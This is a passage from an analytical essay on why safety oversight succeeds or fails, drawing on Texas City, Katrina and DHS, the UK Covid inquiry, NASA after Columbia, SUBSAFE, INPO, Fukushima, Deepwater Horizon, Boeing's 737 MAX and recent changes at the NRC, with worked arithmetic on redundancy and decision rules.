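But the refinery did have informative near misses. The board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most previous start-ups. BP had not investigated these events. Its managers watched the number that was easy to collect and could be compared between sites. The operators had grown used to running the tower too full.

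Madsen's study of coal mines is also consistent with this, because minor accidents reduced later deaths far less than fatal ones did. People may simply find minor injuries less frightening, but they may also learn little from them about what kills miners.

### What makes a near miss informative

A near miss is most informative when it went through most of the steps that lead to a disaster and stopped by luck. The earlier releases at Texas City that did not catch fire needed little more than a spark to become disasters. A twisted ankle at the same refinery involves none of the steps that lead to an explosion.

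Near misses are also more useful when someone can estimate the chance of the missing step without waiting for it to happen. At Texas City, engineers could have counted the vehicles and other sources of ignition near the stack. Over the Potomac, the FAA and the Army could have compared the 75-foot gap with the errors they allowed in helicopter altimeters. Sandman's safety professional can get her ratio this way when no other plant has had the disaster.

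Records of occasions when nothing went wrong matter as well. The shuttle engineers learned less than they could have about the effect of temperature because they did not compare damaged rings with undamaged ones. A reporting system that includes only events that alarmed somebody has the same weakness. Radar records every flight, so it can also show how many passed without trouble.

People need to decide beforehand what counts as too close, because it is easy to move the limit after a safe outcome. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. A fixed definition would stop reviewers from dismissing events one at a time, though it might not be enough, since NASA had a formal restriction on launches and waived it flight after flight.

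These methods help least with disasters that nobody has imagined. Before the Aloha flight, engineers would have seen few near misses even in a perfect register of small fuselage cracks, because they did not expect the cracks to join up so suddenly.

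## Whether more agencies, layers and backups help

Before the collision over the Potomac, people could report a close call near the airport through five separate channels, and the FAA also had its radar data. Yet no one moved the helicopter route. Some would blame the number of bodies involved and merge them. Government reformers have often taken this view, treating two agencies with the same job as a waste of money.

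The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap between government departments in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He pointed out that engineers make reliable machines out of unreliable parts by duplicating the parts. A car with two separate brake circuits can still stop if one leaks. Government departments are unreliable too, so if reformers remove every overlap, nobody is left to catch a department's mistake. Landau saw the American constitution as a system of deliberate duplication, in which two chambers, a president with a veto, the courts and the states can each stop an error that the others have let through.

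In *Parallel Systems* (1985), Jonathan Bendor looked for these benefits in American public transport. In Minneapolis and St Paul, for example, two public agencies favoured different plans for the region's transport, so each had a reason to look for mistakes in the other's figures. Such arrangements are hard to maintain because a legislature looking for savings can see what the second agency costs but not the errors it prevents.

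### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose a hospital's backup generators each fail to start 1 time in 100, like the reactor pumps in the earlier example. If they fail independently, a second generator cuts the chance that none starts to 1 in 10,000, and a third cuts it to 1 in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each generator's failures are common-cause failures, from contaminated fuel in a shared tank, for example. If p is the chance that one generator fails, β is the share of failures with a common cause, and n is the number of generators, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

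βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The first term does not contain n, so buying more generators cannot reduce it. The table shows how many times in 10,000 all the generators fail.

| Generators | No shared causes | 1% of failures share a cause | 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Even if 5% of failures are shared, a second generator is well worth buying because it cuts the risk about seventeenfold. Adding a third on the same fuel tank would cut the remaining risk by only about 15%. A hospital with two generators would gain much more by giving each its own tank. If that lowered the shared failures from 5% to 1%, the risk would fall by two-thirds.

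Nobody has measured β for government agencies, and it is probably far higher than 5%. Two agencies may hire from the same universities, buy the same data, consult the same professors and lose staff in the same round of cuts. A second agency can still be worth having, depending on how differently it works from the first.

### How backups can make things worse

Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra backup can be worse than useless. He considered proposals made after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to post more guards at nuclear sites, and described three ways in which added protection can backfire.

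The first is that a backup can itself introduce a common cause of failure. A guard who knows where the keys are, for example, can help a thief instead of stopping him. If 1 guard in 1,000 would do so, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one such guard, and a site with fifty has nearly a 5% chance. The bomber over Thule, in Sagan's earlier book, was also a safeguard that introduced a new danger.

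The second is that people rely on one another. An inspector who misses one fault in ten lets 10% through. Two equally careful inspectors who work independently let through 1%. But if each relies on the other and so misses one fault in three, together they let through 11%, slightly more than one careful inspector would alone. Generators don't have this problem, because adding a second one doesn't make the first less reliable.

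The third is that people take more risk behind the added protection. Suppose the river district builds a second levee that halves the chance of the town flooding, and the council then allows three times as many houses on the low ground. The expected number of flooded houses rises by half, even though each house is safer. Something similar happened with the space shuttle, whose backup seals made damage to the primary ones seem acceptable.

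Landau knew that duplicates have to be independent, so none of this refutes his argument. But it does mean that an arrangement can't be judged by counting the organisations in it. Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security, for instance, was extensively duplicated.

### The Department of Homeland Security

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in response to the attacks of 2001, combining 22 agencies, including FEMA, with 183,000 staff. After Hurricane Katrina, Richard Posner noted in The New Republic that 88 congressional committees and subcommittees oversaw the department and its spending. Apparently none had noticed that it had no workable plan for the aftermath of a catastrophe, although by Landau's reasoning some should have caught what the others missed. Sagan's second problem is one likely explanation, since each committee could easily assume that the plan was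 another's responsibility.

Posner's main complaint was that a new layer of management on top of existing agencies demoralises them, makes them compete for the favour of a common boss, and delays and garbles information on its way up. FEMA now came under the secretary of homeland security, so any plan it drew up for a large catastrophe needed the secretary's approval as well as the White House's, and the secretary had too many other duties to be an expert on disasters. The job of running FEMA also mattered less than before, which made it easier for politicians to give senior posts there to people they owed a favour. When the hurricane came, the head of FEMA had to consult a superior, and Posner considered both of them amateurs.

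Posner wanted an emergency plan with a named commander, so he did not oppose central command in itself. A commander appointed for one emergency shortens the chain of decisions, whereas a permanent department adds steps to it.

Perrow, in *The Disaster After 9/11* (2006), also thought the department was a mistake, but for different reasons. He argued that Congress had chosen central control for a problem that needed coordination. A small agency whose staff all do similar work can manage with orders from the top. A huge one has too many different tasks and skills for that. Its parts need freedom to do their own work, provided that somebody tells them the policy, checks that they follow it and makes them share information. Otherwise decentralisation becomes fragmentation, which he thought was the problem before 2001. Under President Clinton, for example, the FBI and the CIA had orders to exchange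 staff, but nobody followed up and they never did.

Perrow gave at least as much weight to officials' beliefs about the threat. Forty years of the Cold War had led them to expect missiles from hostile states. In the months before the September 11 attacks, the president's national security team met formally nearly 100 times and discussed terrorism at only two of the meetings. Soon after the attacks, the administration made an expanded missile defence system a high priority. Reorganising agencies does little to correct this kind of error, since they may all share the same beliefs.

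The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. If Posner is right, removing the layer should have improved FEMA's performance. Perrow's diagnosis favours the office of about fifty people that the White House ran from October 2001, under Tom Ridge, to coordinate the agencies without absorbing them. But that office achieved little in its nine months. Perrow blames the president's lack of interest. He may well be right, but this weakens the case for the office, because he accepts that it needed an unusually active White House and that a department did not. If presidents have short horizons, their interest in a rare danger will fade in quiet years, and a coordinator with no power of his own will then be able to do little.

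FEMA's history doesn't fully support blaming the added layer. In 1992 it was an independent agency that reported directly to the White House, and critics still condemned its slow response to Hurricane Andrew. After Katrina, Congress kept FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security but in 2006 gave its head the right to advise the president directly. Observers generally thought it handled Hurricane Sandy in 2012 much better. The Coast Guard is an even stronger counterexample. It had been in the same department since 2003, yet its crews rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina. Its local commanders could send out helicopters and boats without asking Washington first. An extra layer seems to do most damage when the people below it have to wait for its permission.

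### Britain's pandemic planners

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) gives the fullest account of an over-organised system for preparing for a rare catastrophe. It reproduces charts of the bodies involved as of August 2019, which people at the inquiry called "spaghetti diagrams".

The Department of Health and Social Care led on pandemics, under a model that makes one department responsible for each national risk. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, in the Cabinet Office, coordinated emergency planning but had no authority over other departments' preparations. The health department had run a programme board for pandemic influenza since 2007. In March 2017 ministers added a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. It brought in 14 departments and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and its work overlapped with the older board's. There were nine main scientific advisory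 groups. Public Health England, the agency that dealt with outbreaks, had at least nine teams supporting its preparations, from mathematical modellers to specialists in insect-borne disease.

The large number of bodies did not prevent gaps in planning. Emma Reed, the health department official who co-chaired the readiness board from early 2018, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. A separate programme dealt with dangerous diseases that are usually confined to small outbreaks, and officials gave too little thought to whether its methods could help control a pandemic.

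Hallett concludes that the system was inefficient, left gaps because its parts worked separately, and produced groups and documents instead of skills and equipment. No witness could give her a good reason for its complexity. The only defence was that the people who worked in it generally understood it.

She is persuasive about the waste, but it is less certain that complexity caused the gaps. The bodies also shared an assumption that could have produced the same gaps in a much simpler system.

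### One assessment, copied four times

In 2018 officials told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that there was a 3% chance of an influenza pandemic in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. In the reasonable worst case, 750,000 people would die. Using the past frequency as a probability gives only a rough estimate, since three pandemics in a century are compatible with a yearly chance of between about 0.6% and 9%. The 3% figure was still defensible for influenza. The larger mistake was to plan as if no other disease could cause a pandemic.

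Before Covid-19, the UK's national risk assessment had just two scenarios for infectious disease in people. One was pandemic influenza, and the other was a new disease that officials assumed would infect and kill far fewer people. Planners based that assumption on two coronavirus diseases that had stayed small. SARS had infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, and MERS had infected about 2,500. Covid-19 fitted neither scenario, because it was a new disease that spread as widely as influenza. By June 2023 it had been involved in more than 225,000 deaths in the UK.

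Hallett lists five flaws in the assessment:

- Officials relied too heavily on the single scenario of pandemic influenza.
- They planned to cope with the illness and deaths rather than to stop the disease from spreading.
- They paid too little attention to how one crisis sets off others, including the damage done by the response itself.
- They underestimated long-term risks and the number of people whom poor health or poverty would make vulnerable.
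- They did not connect the assessment closely enough to a plan, so nobody concentrated on what a response would need, such as a system for testing and tracing.

In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, warned that people could mistake reasonable worst-case scenarios for predictions.

The four UK governments in practice used one risk assessment, although health is largely devolved and they might have caught one another's errors. Scottish officials took the UK document and replaced the population figures with Scottish ones. Wales relied on the UK assessment. Northern Ireland had applied the UK method to its own risk assessment in 2013 and did not update it before the pandemic. The flaws in the UK assessment passed to the others, and adding more governments that used the same document would not have helped.

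The UK's only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, had the same weakness. It did not adequately cover prevention, whether a response would be proportionate to the danger, or how a response would affect the economy and people's lives. Ministers virtually abandoned it the first time it was used in a real pandemic. The flawed assumption that a disease will spread whatever planners do probably explains Reed's evidence better than the number of committees does. Planners who assume this have little reason to discuss contact tracing, however few boards they sit on.

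### Exercise Cygnus and the committee that stopped meeting

A rehearsal can fail to expose a shared assumption if its scenario rests on it. In October 2016 more than 900 people from national and local bodies spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the peak of a severe influenza pandemic. They concluded that Britain's plans and capacity could not cope with such an event. Cygnus tested the influenza plan well and found real faults in it, but because its scenario was also influenza, it could not show that the plan was for the wrong disease. Earlier that year health officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak and discussed quarantine and contact tracing, but the pandemic strategy did not include those lessons.

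The follow-up to Cygnus shows more clearly how structure mattered. Under David Cameron, a sub-committee of ministers oversaw preparations for emergencies of all kinds. Cameron listened to Oliver Letwin, who usually ran it, and both men told the inquiry that this was necessary to get things done. The sub-committee last met in February 2017, four months after the exercise, and the government formally removed it from its list of committees in July 2019. It had set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to coordinate the follow-up work, but the board consisted of officials. From late 2018 the government moved many of the people working on pandemic plans to preparations for a no-deal Brexit, and much of the follow-up work was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived.

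Abolishing that sub-committee made the system simpler, but it also left no group of ministers responsible for checking whether departments were ready. Britain still had plenty of groups that could study a pandemic and write about it, but it had just abolished the one that could tell several departments what to do. Hallett's evidence therefore does not support cutting committees in general.

Northern Ireland had a more extreme version of the problem, with no ministers from January 2017 to January 2020 because the parties could not agree to share power. Civil servants kept public services running but could not introduce primary legislation or exercise powers that belonged to ministers. The health department recorded in its 2018 to 2019 risk register that the health service might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. It told the inquiry that it had lacked the resources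 to do enough about this.

### What the inquiry recommended and what the government did

Hallett first recommends simplifying the system. Each of the four governments should have one ministerial committee for emergencies that affect the whole of society, chaired by that government's leader or deputy leader, and one group of senior officials to carry out the committee's decisions. They should set these up within a year and reduce the number of other groups within two. Her second recommendation is to stop having a single department lead on such emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge, because a health department cannot settle a dispute with the Treasury about paying people to stay at home.

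Her tenth recommendation is for Parliament to create a new independent body, with its powers set out in law, to advise the four governments, assess how well prepared they are and recommend what they need. It should also consult charities and local directors of public health on protecting vulnerable people. It was to start work by July 2025, within 12 months of her report, without waiting for the law to pass.

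Proposing another institution is consistent with complaining of a labyrinth, because the first two recommendations are about who decides and the tenth is about who checks. The new body would have no power to give orders. It would also have given some protection against the shared assumption, provided its members were not just drawn from the existing advisory groups.

In January 2025, the UK Government (2025) said it broadly agreed with the recommendations. It had already set up a single Cabinet committee on resilience, with the health secretary as a standing member. However, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, chaired the committee instead of the prime minister or deputy prime minister. The Cabinet Office would have a larger role in preparing for the worst risks, but individual departments would keep the lead because, the government argued, they know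 their own subjects best.

In response to the tenth recommendation, the UK Government accepted that independent advice and assessment were essential, but did not commit to a statutory body. It said it would "spend further time working on the appropriate solution". It also pointed to other sources of challenge, including eight new standing expert groups, each with an independent chair, to examine the national risk assessment.

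Eighteen months later there was still no such body, and the government's July 2026 implementation report (UK Government, 2026) does not mention one. The closest equivalent in the report is the government's promise of independent panels of technical experts from outside government to examine preparations for the gravest emergencies. The Cabinet Office had run a pilot in December 2025 but had yet to launch the full programme. The panels might be useful critics, but they depend on the Cabinet Office more than a statutory body would, because it designed the programme, convenes the panels and leads much of the work they will examine.

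Other changes partly correct the flaws Hallett found. Officials have extended pandemic planning to all five routes by which diseases spread. They are considering using several scenarios for each risk instead of one, with any changes to follow from 2027. The UK Government has also held Exercise Pegasus, the country's largest ever pandemic exercise. Its findings helped shape a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, but the government doesn't expect to deliver the full report until winter 2026. Hallett had asked for such reports within three months.

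Simplification is less evident. The government merged two Cabinet Office units into one directorate in 2025. But it has also created or announced a national resilience forum, a floods taskforce, a ministerial group for the four nations, a resilience academy and five local chief resilience officers. Some of these may be worth having, but together they suggest that the government is still mostly adding bodies and posts rather than simplifying.

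### Watching and deciding

Landau's argument is strongest for bodies that watch for danger. If any one of several watchers can raise the alarm, each new one reduces the chance that a danger goes unseen. The effect of adding a decision-maker, by contrast, depends on the rule for combining decisions.

Suppose three officials each judge whether a town should evacuate. When the levee is about to fail, each recognises it 90% of the time. On days when the river is high but the levee will hold, each wrongly wants to evacuate 5% of the time. If they judge independently, the results are as follows.

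| Who must agree before people leave | Chance of no evacuation when the town needs one | Chance of a needless evacuation on a high-river day |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The officials are equally good in every row of the table. Requiring all three to agree makes a failure to act about 270 times as likely as letting any one of them give the order, but it nearly eliminates false alarms. In the 1990s, the political scientist Larry Heimann made a similar point about NASA, arguing that a structure designed to prevent one kind of error tends to make the other more likely. Everyone should have to agree before launching a nuclear weapon, but one official may be enough to warn a town.

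FEMA's place in the new department resembled the arrangement in the bottom row, because any one of several officials could stop a plan. Overlapping jurisdictions can be worse than any arrangement in the table, because there is no settled rule for combining the officials' judgements.

Overlap in detection and overlap in authority have different effects, but a rule of many watchers and one decision-maker would be too simple. The 88 committees all failed to notice that there was no plan, and the four British governments copied from one another when watching for risks. Extra watchers also raise more false alarms, a risk Hallett acknowledges in wider disease surveillance. At the Potomac, the controllers spotted the danger, but the people who could have moved the route were under no effective pressure to answer them. A second watcher helps most when it uses different evidence from the first and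 when a named person has to reply to its reports.

Most of these cases, like Turner's inquiry reports, come from failures, so they are weak evidence for any precise rule. Nobody has compared a large number of similar agencies with more and less overlap. It can also be safe for one person both to watch for danger and to act on it. Any sailor who can stop flights on a carrier does both, but a mistaken halt delays flights by only a few minutes. A mistaken order to close every school in the country would do much more harm, and few people would want nine advisory groups to have the power to give it.

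## Whether outside oversight keeps organisations careful in quiet years

Safety overseers can lose interest in danger as easily as the people they oversee. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress set up an outside panel to advise NASA and made the agency create separate safety offices. But NASA's programmes paid for the offices that checked them. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission asked for an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The agency opened an office at its headquarters but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. Government auditors complained about this in 1990, and a review team made much the same complaint in 1999, before Columbia broke up in February 2003.

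The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) sets out this history and asks what kind of oversight could last.

### What the Columbia board found

The board consulted Weick, Roberts and Vaughan, among others, and drew on both high reliability theory and normal accident theory without fully accepting either. It used high reliability theory to describe the culture NASA needed and to argue against treating accidents as inevitable, since managers who do so may accept risks they could have removed. It also took into account Perrow's warning that extra layers of protection make a system more complex. The board concluded that NASA had to change who held power over the shuttle, because better procedures alone would not be enough.

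Between the return to flight in 1988 and the loss of Columbia, the shuttle flew 87 missions safely. In 2001, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a senior NASA official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The safe flights were weak evidence for that claim. In all, the shuttle had two losses in 113 flights, which suggests a risk of about 1 in 57 per flight. At that rate, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row is about one in five. Meanwhile, the programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA had cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. More than a third of the waivers for critical parts had not been reviewed in ten years.

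The International Space Station was also late and over budget, and NASA feared losing the support of Congress and the White House if it did not launch a key section by 19 February 2004. Meeting that date required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the board thought the evidence supported the workforce. After foam hit a booster on an Atlantis flight in 2002, NASA asked engineers to find the cause, but set their deadline after the next launch and then postponed it until after Columbia's launch.

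After foam struck the shuttle Columbia, engineers asked for photographs of it in orbit, and NASA managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that might have shown it. The board that investigated the accident thought managers should instead have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main remedy was an independent technical authority. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would remain part of NASA, but headquarters would fund it directly and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. At a press conference transcribed by SpaceRef, a board member explained that it had to be separate from "the program that has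 the schedule". At a hearing covered in SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, said he wanted a lasting process because he expected cost and schedule pressures to return within 18 months.

### What NASA did with the proposal

NASA adopted the name and part of the idea. It gave technical authority to selected engineers, safety officers and doctors, mostly at its field centres, rather than to one central body. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explained that the agency paid these people separately from the programmes they checked, and that their rulings on waivers of agency requirements were binding unless a higher official overruled them. But programmes could waive any extra requirements they had set themselves. If a technical authority objected to some other decision, the manager could generally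 go ahead "at risk" while more senior officials considered the dispute.

Some of the old habits survived even the two and a half years when the shuttle was grounded. Seven members of the group that checked NASA's response to the board described these habits in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They thought an unrealistic launch date had kept engineers from choosing the best solutions. At one review, a senior manager remarked that items did not have to be certified to fly, and nobody objected. Spaceflight Now reported that the group's leaders defended NASA and said the seven did not speak for the whole group. No member advised against launching. The next shuttle to fly, Discovery, shed another large piece of foam, which narrowly missed its wing.

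The shuttle flew 22 times after the Columbia accident without another loss, which is too few flights to tell whether the reforms worked. NASA then began to dismantle some of them. It had required a single independent review board for each project, and an office with its own staff managed the reviews. In 2015, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General (2025), a senior official closed that office and handed the reviews to the directorates and centres that ran the projects.

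In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre while carrying its first two astronauts to the space station. NASA did not declare a serious mishap until February 2026. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said it should have done so at the start and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026). The safety panel that Congress created after Apollo 1 has outlasted several safety offices, but it can only advise. NASA reported the same month that the panel had listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

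### Submarines after the Thresher

The Columbia board took its idea of a technical authority largely from the US Navy. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank on a test dive with 129 people aboard. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme meant only to keep water out of submarines and to make sure the crew can resurface if water gets in.

SUBSAFE's main power is certification. Until inspectors had certified a submarine, the Navy restricted how deep it could dive and how it could manoeuvre. If a manager wants to depart from a requirement, the engineers in charge of it and a separate group that checks compliance must both approve. Neither group is responsible for the submarine's cost or delivery date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that SUBSAFE was fairly immune to budget pressure, and that the Navy used the loss of the Thresher in its training.

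Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only the Scorpion, in 1968, which had not completed SUBSAFE certification. Many of the earlier losses were small diesel boats from before the Second World War, so the comparison makes SUBSAFE look more effective than it was. But the Navy lost three submarines at sea between the end of that war and April 1963. If losses had continued at that pace, the chance of going from 1968 until now without one would be less than 1 in 10,000.

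Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but SUBSAFE may not deserve all the credit, because designs, steel, welding and crew training improved over the same years. The programme also does not cover some dangers. In 2005 the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed because its crew did not know the mountain was there. One sailor died, but the hull held and the boat surfaced.

The Navy's nuclear reactors have a separate overseer, Naval Reactors, which controls them from design to disposal. Its director serves for at least eight years, and its headquarters staff regularly rotate into field jobs. When nobody at a meeting disagrees, managers have to look for objections themselves. By 2003, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 people about NASA's Challenger accident.

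The board was impressed that naval reactors had run for 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. This is weaker evidence than the submarine record, because a fleet with the core-melt rate that Rose and Sweeting estimated for commercial reactors would have about a 23% chance of running that long without a core melt.

In the board's most direct comparison, military rocket launches that the independent Aerospace Corporation had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the figures came from the corporation's own briefing, and the two groups may have used different rockets or had very different budgets.

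Even SUBSAFE needed renewal. In the mid-1980s, about twenty years after the Thresher sank, the Navy reviewed whether discipline had slipped and set up a new office to audit compliance, without waiting for another submarine to sink.

### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. They had learned that one company's mistake could turn the public and the government against all of them. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

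INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers and operators from other companies, who can recognise a badly run control room from experience. INPO gives each plant a grade, which it keeps from the public but discusses with the chief executives of all the member companies. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. After a major accident at any reactor, federal law can require the owners of all the others to pay more than $150 million per reactor towards the damage.

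INPO cannot shut a reactor, and for years its criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. INPO's criticism had more effect once the plant was no longer earning money. Its president wrote to the company's directors, and the company's two top executives soon left.

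Meltdowns are too rare to judge INPO by, so its supporters point to everyday performance. In 1980 American reactors produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year. By the early 2000s the figure was about 90%, and emergency shutdowns had become much less common. INPO probably helped, but the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and companies with several reactors bought plants from owners with only one. Deregulated electricity markets also gave owners a stronger reason to avoid breakdowns. Every American reactor belonged to INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare them with.

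In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspections had caught it. The NRC had suspected that reactors like this one might have cracks and wanted an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the owner keep the reactor running until February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that it did so in large part to spare the company expense.

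### Japan's nuclear regulator

Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between posts in the ministry every few years, so the people negotiating with the power companies usually knew less about reactors than the companies did. Some officials later took jobs in the industry.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear accident was man-made and that the industry had captured its regulators. It found that by 2006 the regulator and Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the plant, knew that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all its power. The regulator did not order the company to fix this. In 2008 the company's own engineers calculated that a wave might reach 15.7 metres, far above the height the plant could withstand. The company gave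 the regulator that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The regulator cannot fully explain the Fukushima disaster, because the Onagawa nuclear plant had the same regulator and shut down safely. Onagawa, which belonged to another company, was closer to the earthquake and met a wave of similar height. It survived largely because its builders had put it on higher ground than they had to. A company can do more than its regulator demands, but the people living near Fukushima had no protection if the plant's owner did not.

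In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one and placed restrictions on staff returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the new regulator refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because of a possible active fault beneath it.

### The offshore drilling regulator

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. The rig's federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them. A presidential commission found that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate its work. It had about 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf, and could not match the pay that oil companies offered skilled engineers. One inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating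 for a job there. (For similar reasons, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and the firms that audit them.)

The agency had first proposed in 1991 that companies run formal safety management programmes. The industry resisted, and the programmes became compulsory only after the explosion. Low injury rates offshore were as poor a guide to the risk of a major accident as they were at Texas City, but during those years they made it easy to argue that the existing rules were enough.

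The government then split the agency, so that one body collected revenue, another leased the seabed and a third enforced safety rules. The commission also recommended an industry institute modelled on INPO and warned against putting it under the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies. The industry still founded its Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute.

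### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA doesn't have enough experts to check everything itself, so it has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs and inspect work on its behalf. For decades this oversight from inside the company coincided with great improvements in safety, so delegation does not always fail.

Outside oversight failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. A new flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down on two of these aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the system. Boeing told regulators that a similar system had worked on a military tanker, but the MAX's version differed in important ways that the company did not explain to pilots. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that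 39% of the employees doing the FAA's work who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey had felt undue pressure.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside it were empty. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair some rivets, kept no record of it, and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The FAA then limited MAX production to 38 a month until October 2025. Boeing's own safety report lists changes it has made in response to an expert panel that Congress authorised, according to AviationPros' *Boeing releases 4th annual safety report*.

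Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, argues that outsiders could never fully enforce the practices that made airliners so safe. A regulator can demand extra scrutiny of new designs, for example, but someone has to judge whether a change is a new design or a light modification. Manufacturers also had to be willing to make expensive choices whose benefits they could not measure. If he is right, a regulator can catch bolts missing from a door plug, but safety still depends on engineers and managers who care about the result. He worries about the missing bolts because a company that neglects such a simple task has probably neglected harder ones.

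### What separates the cases

The table compares the overseers on four features that people often credit for the successes. It describes each failed regulator as it was before the accident.

| Overseer | Power to stop work | Independence from schedule and revenue | Staff | Shared penalty for one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy submarine safety | Yes | Strong | Long careers | Yes, since one Navy owns every submarine |
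| INPO | No | Fair, since all members pay for it jointly | Permanent staff, plus experts on loan from members | Yes |
| Japan's nuclear regulator | Yes | Weak | Changed posts every few years | Yes, since all the country's reactors were idle by May 2012 |
| US offshore regulator | Yes | Weak | Hard to recruit and keep | Yes, since the government halted deepwater drilling for months |
| FAA at Boeing | Yes | Weak where Boeing employees did the checking | Too few experienced engineers | Little, since Boeing's main rival gained orders |

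The legal power to stop work matters less than whether officials can use it on an ordinary day, with no accident to justify them, and keep their budgets and careers. All three failed regulators had the power and did not use it in time, while INPO, one of the successes, has never had it. A Navy inspector can withhold a certificate as a routine part of the job, but an official in Tokyo who closed a reactor over a tsunami estimate would have been defying his own ministry.

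A shared penalty was not enough to keep companies careful either. In both Japan's power industry and Gulf drilling, every company suffered for one company's accident, but beforehand the companies had no strong way to inspect one another and punish careless members. INPO's members had both the motive and the means, but the motive came from Three Mile Island, and few people who remember that accident are still working. Experienced officials help here too, because those who have seen several operators cut corners can recognise it without waiting for a disaster.

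These five cases were chosen because they are famous, and the successes had other advantages. The Navy, for example, has no competitors or shareholders. Independence from schedule and revenue best fits the pattern across the cases, but a sixth case could easily break that pattern.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The United States is changing the independence and staffing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose industry has gone decades without a major accident. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit important new rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to reorganise and rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. The May order also requires it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits, and reduce the role of its expert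 advisory committee on reactor safety to the minimum the law requires. In June he dismissed one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. Almost 200 staff left between January and August, according to the Financial Times.

Supporters say the NRC had become so cautious that it did harm. Trump's order says that only two of the reactors the agency has approved since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The agency also charges applicants by the hour, so it earns more when it takes longer. Delays can lead to deaths if companies burn coal or gas instead. Members of both parties want a faster regulator, and in 2024 large majorities in Congress passed a law telling the NRC to work more efficiently. In December 2025 the agency finished its safety review of a new kind of reactor in Wyoming after 18 months instead of the planned 27.

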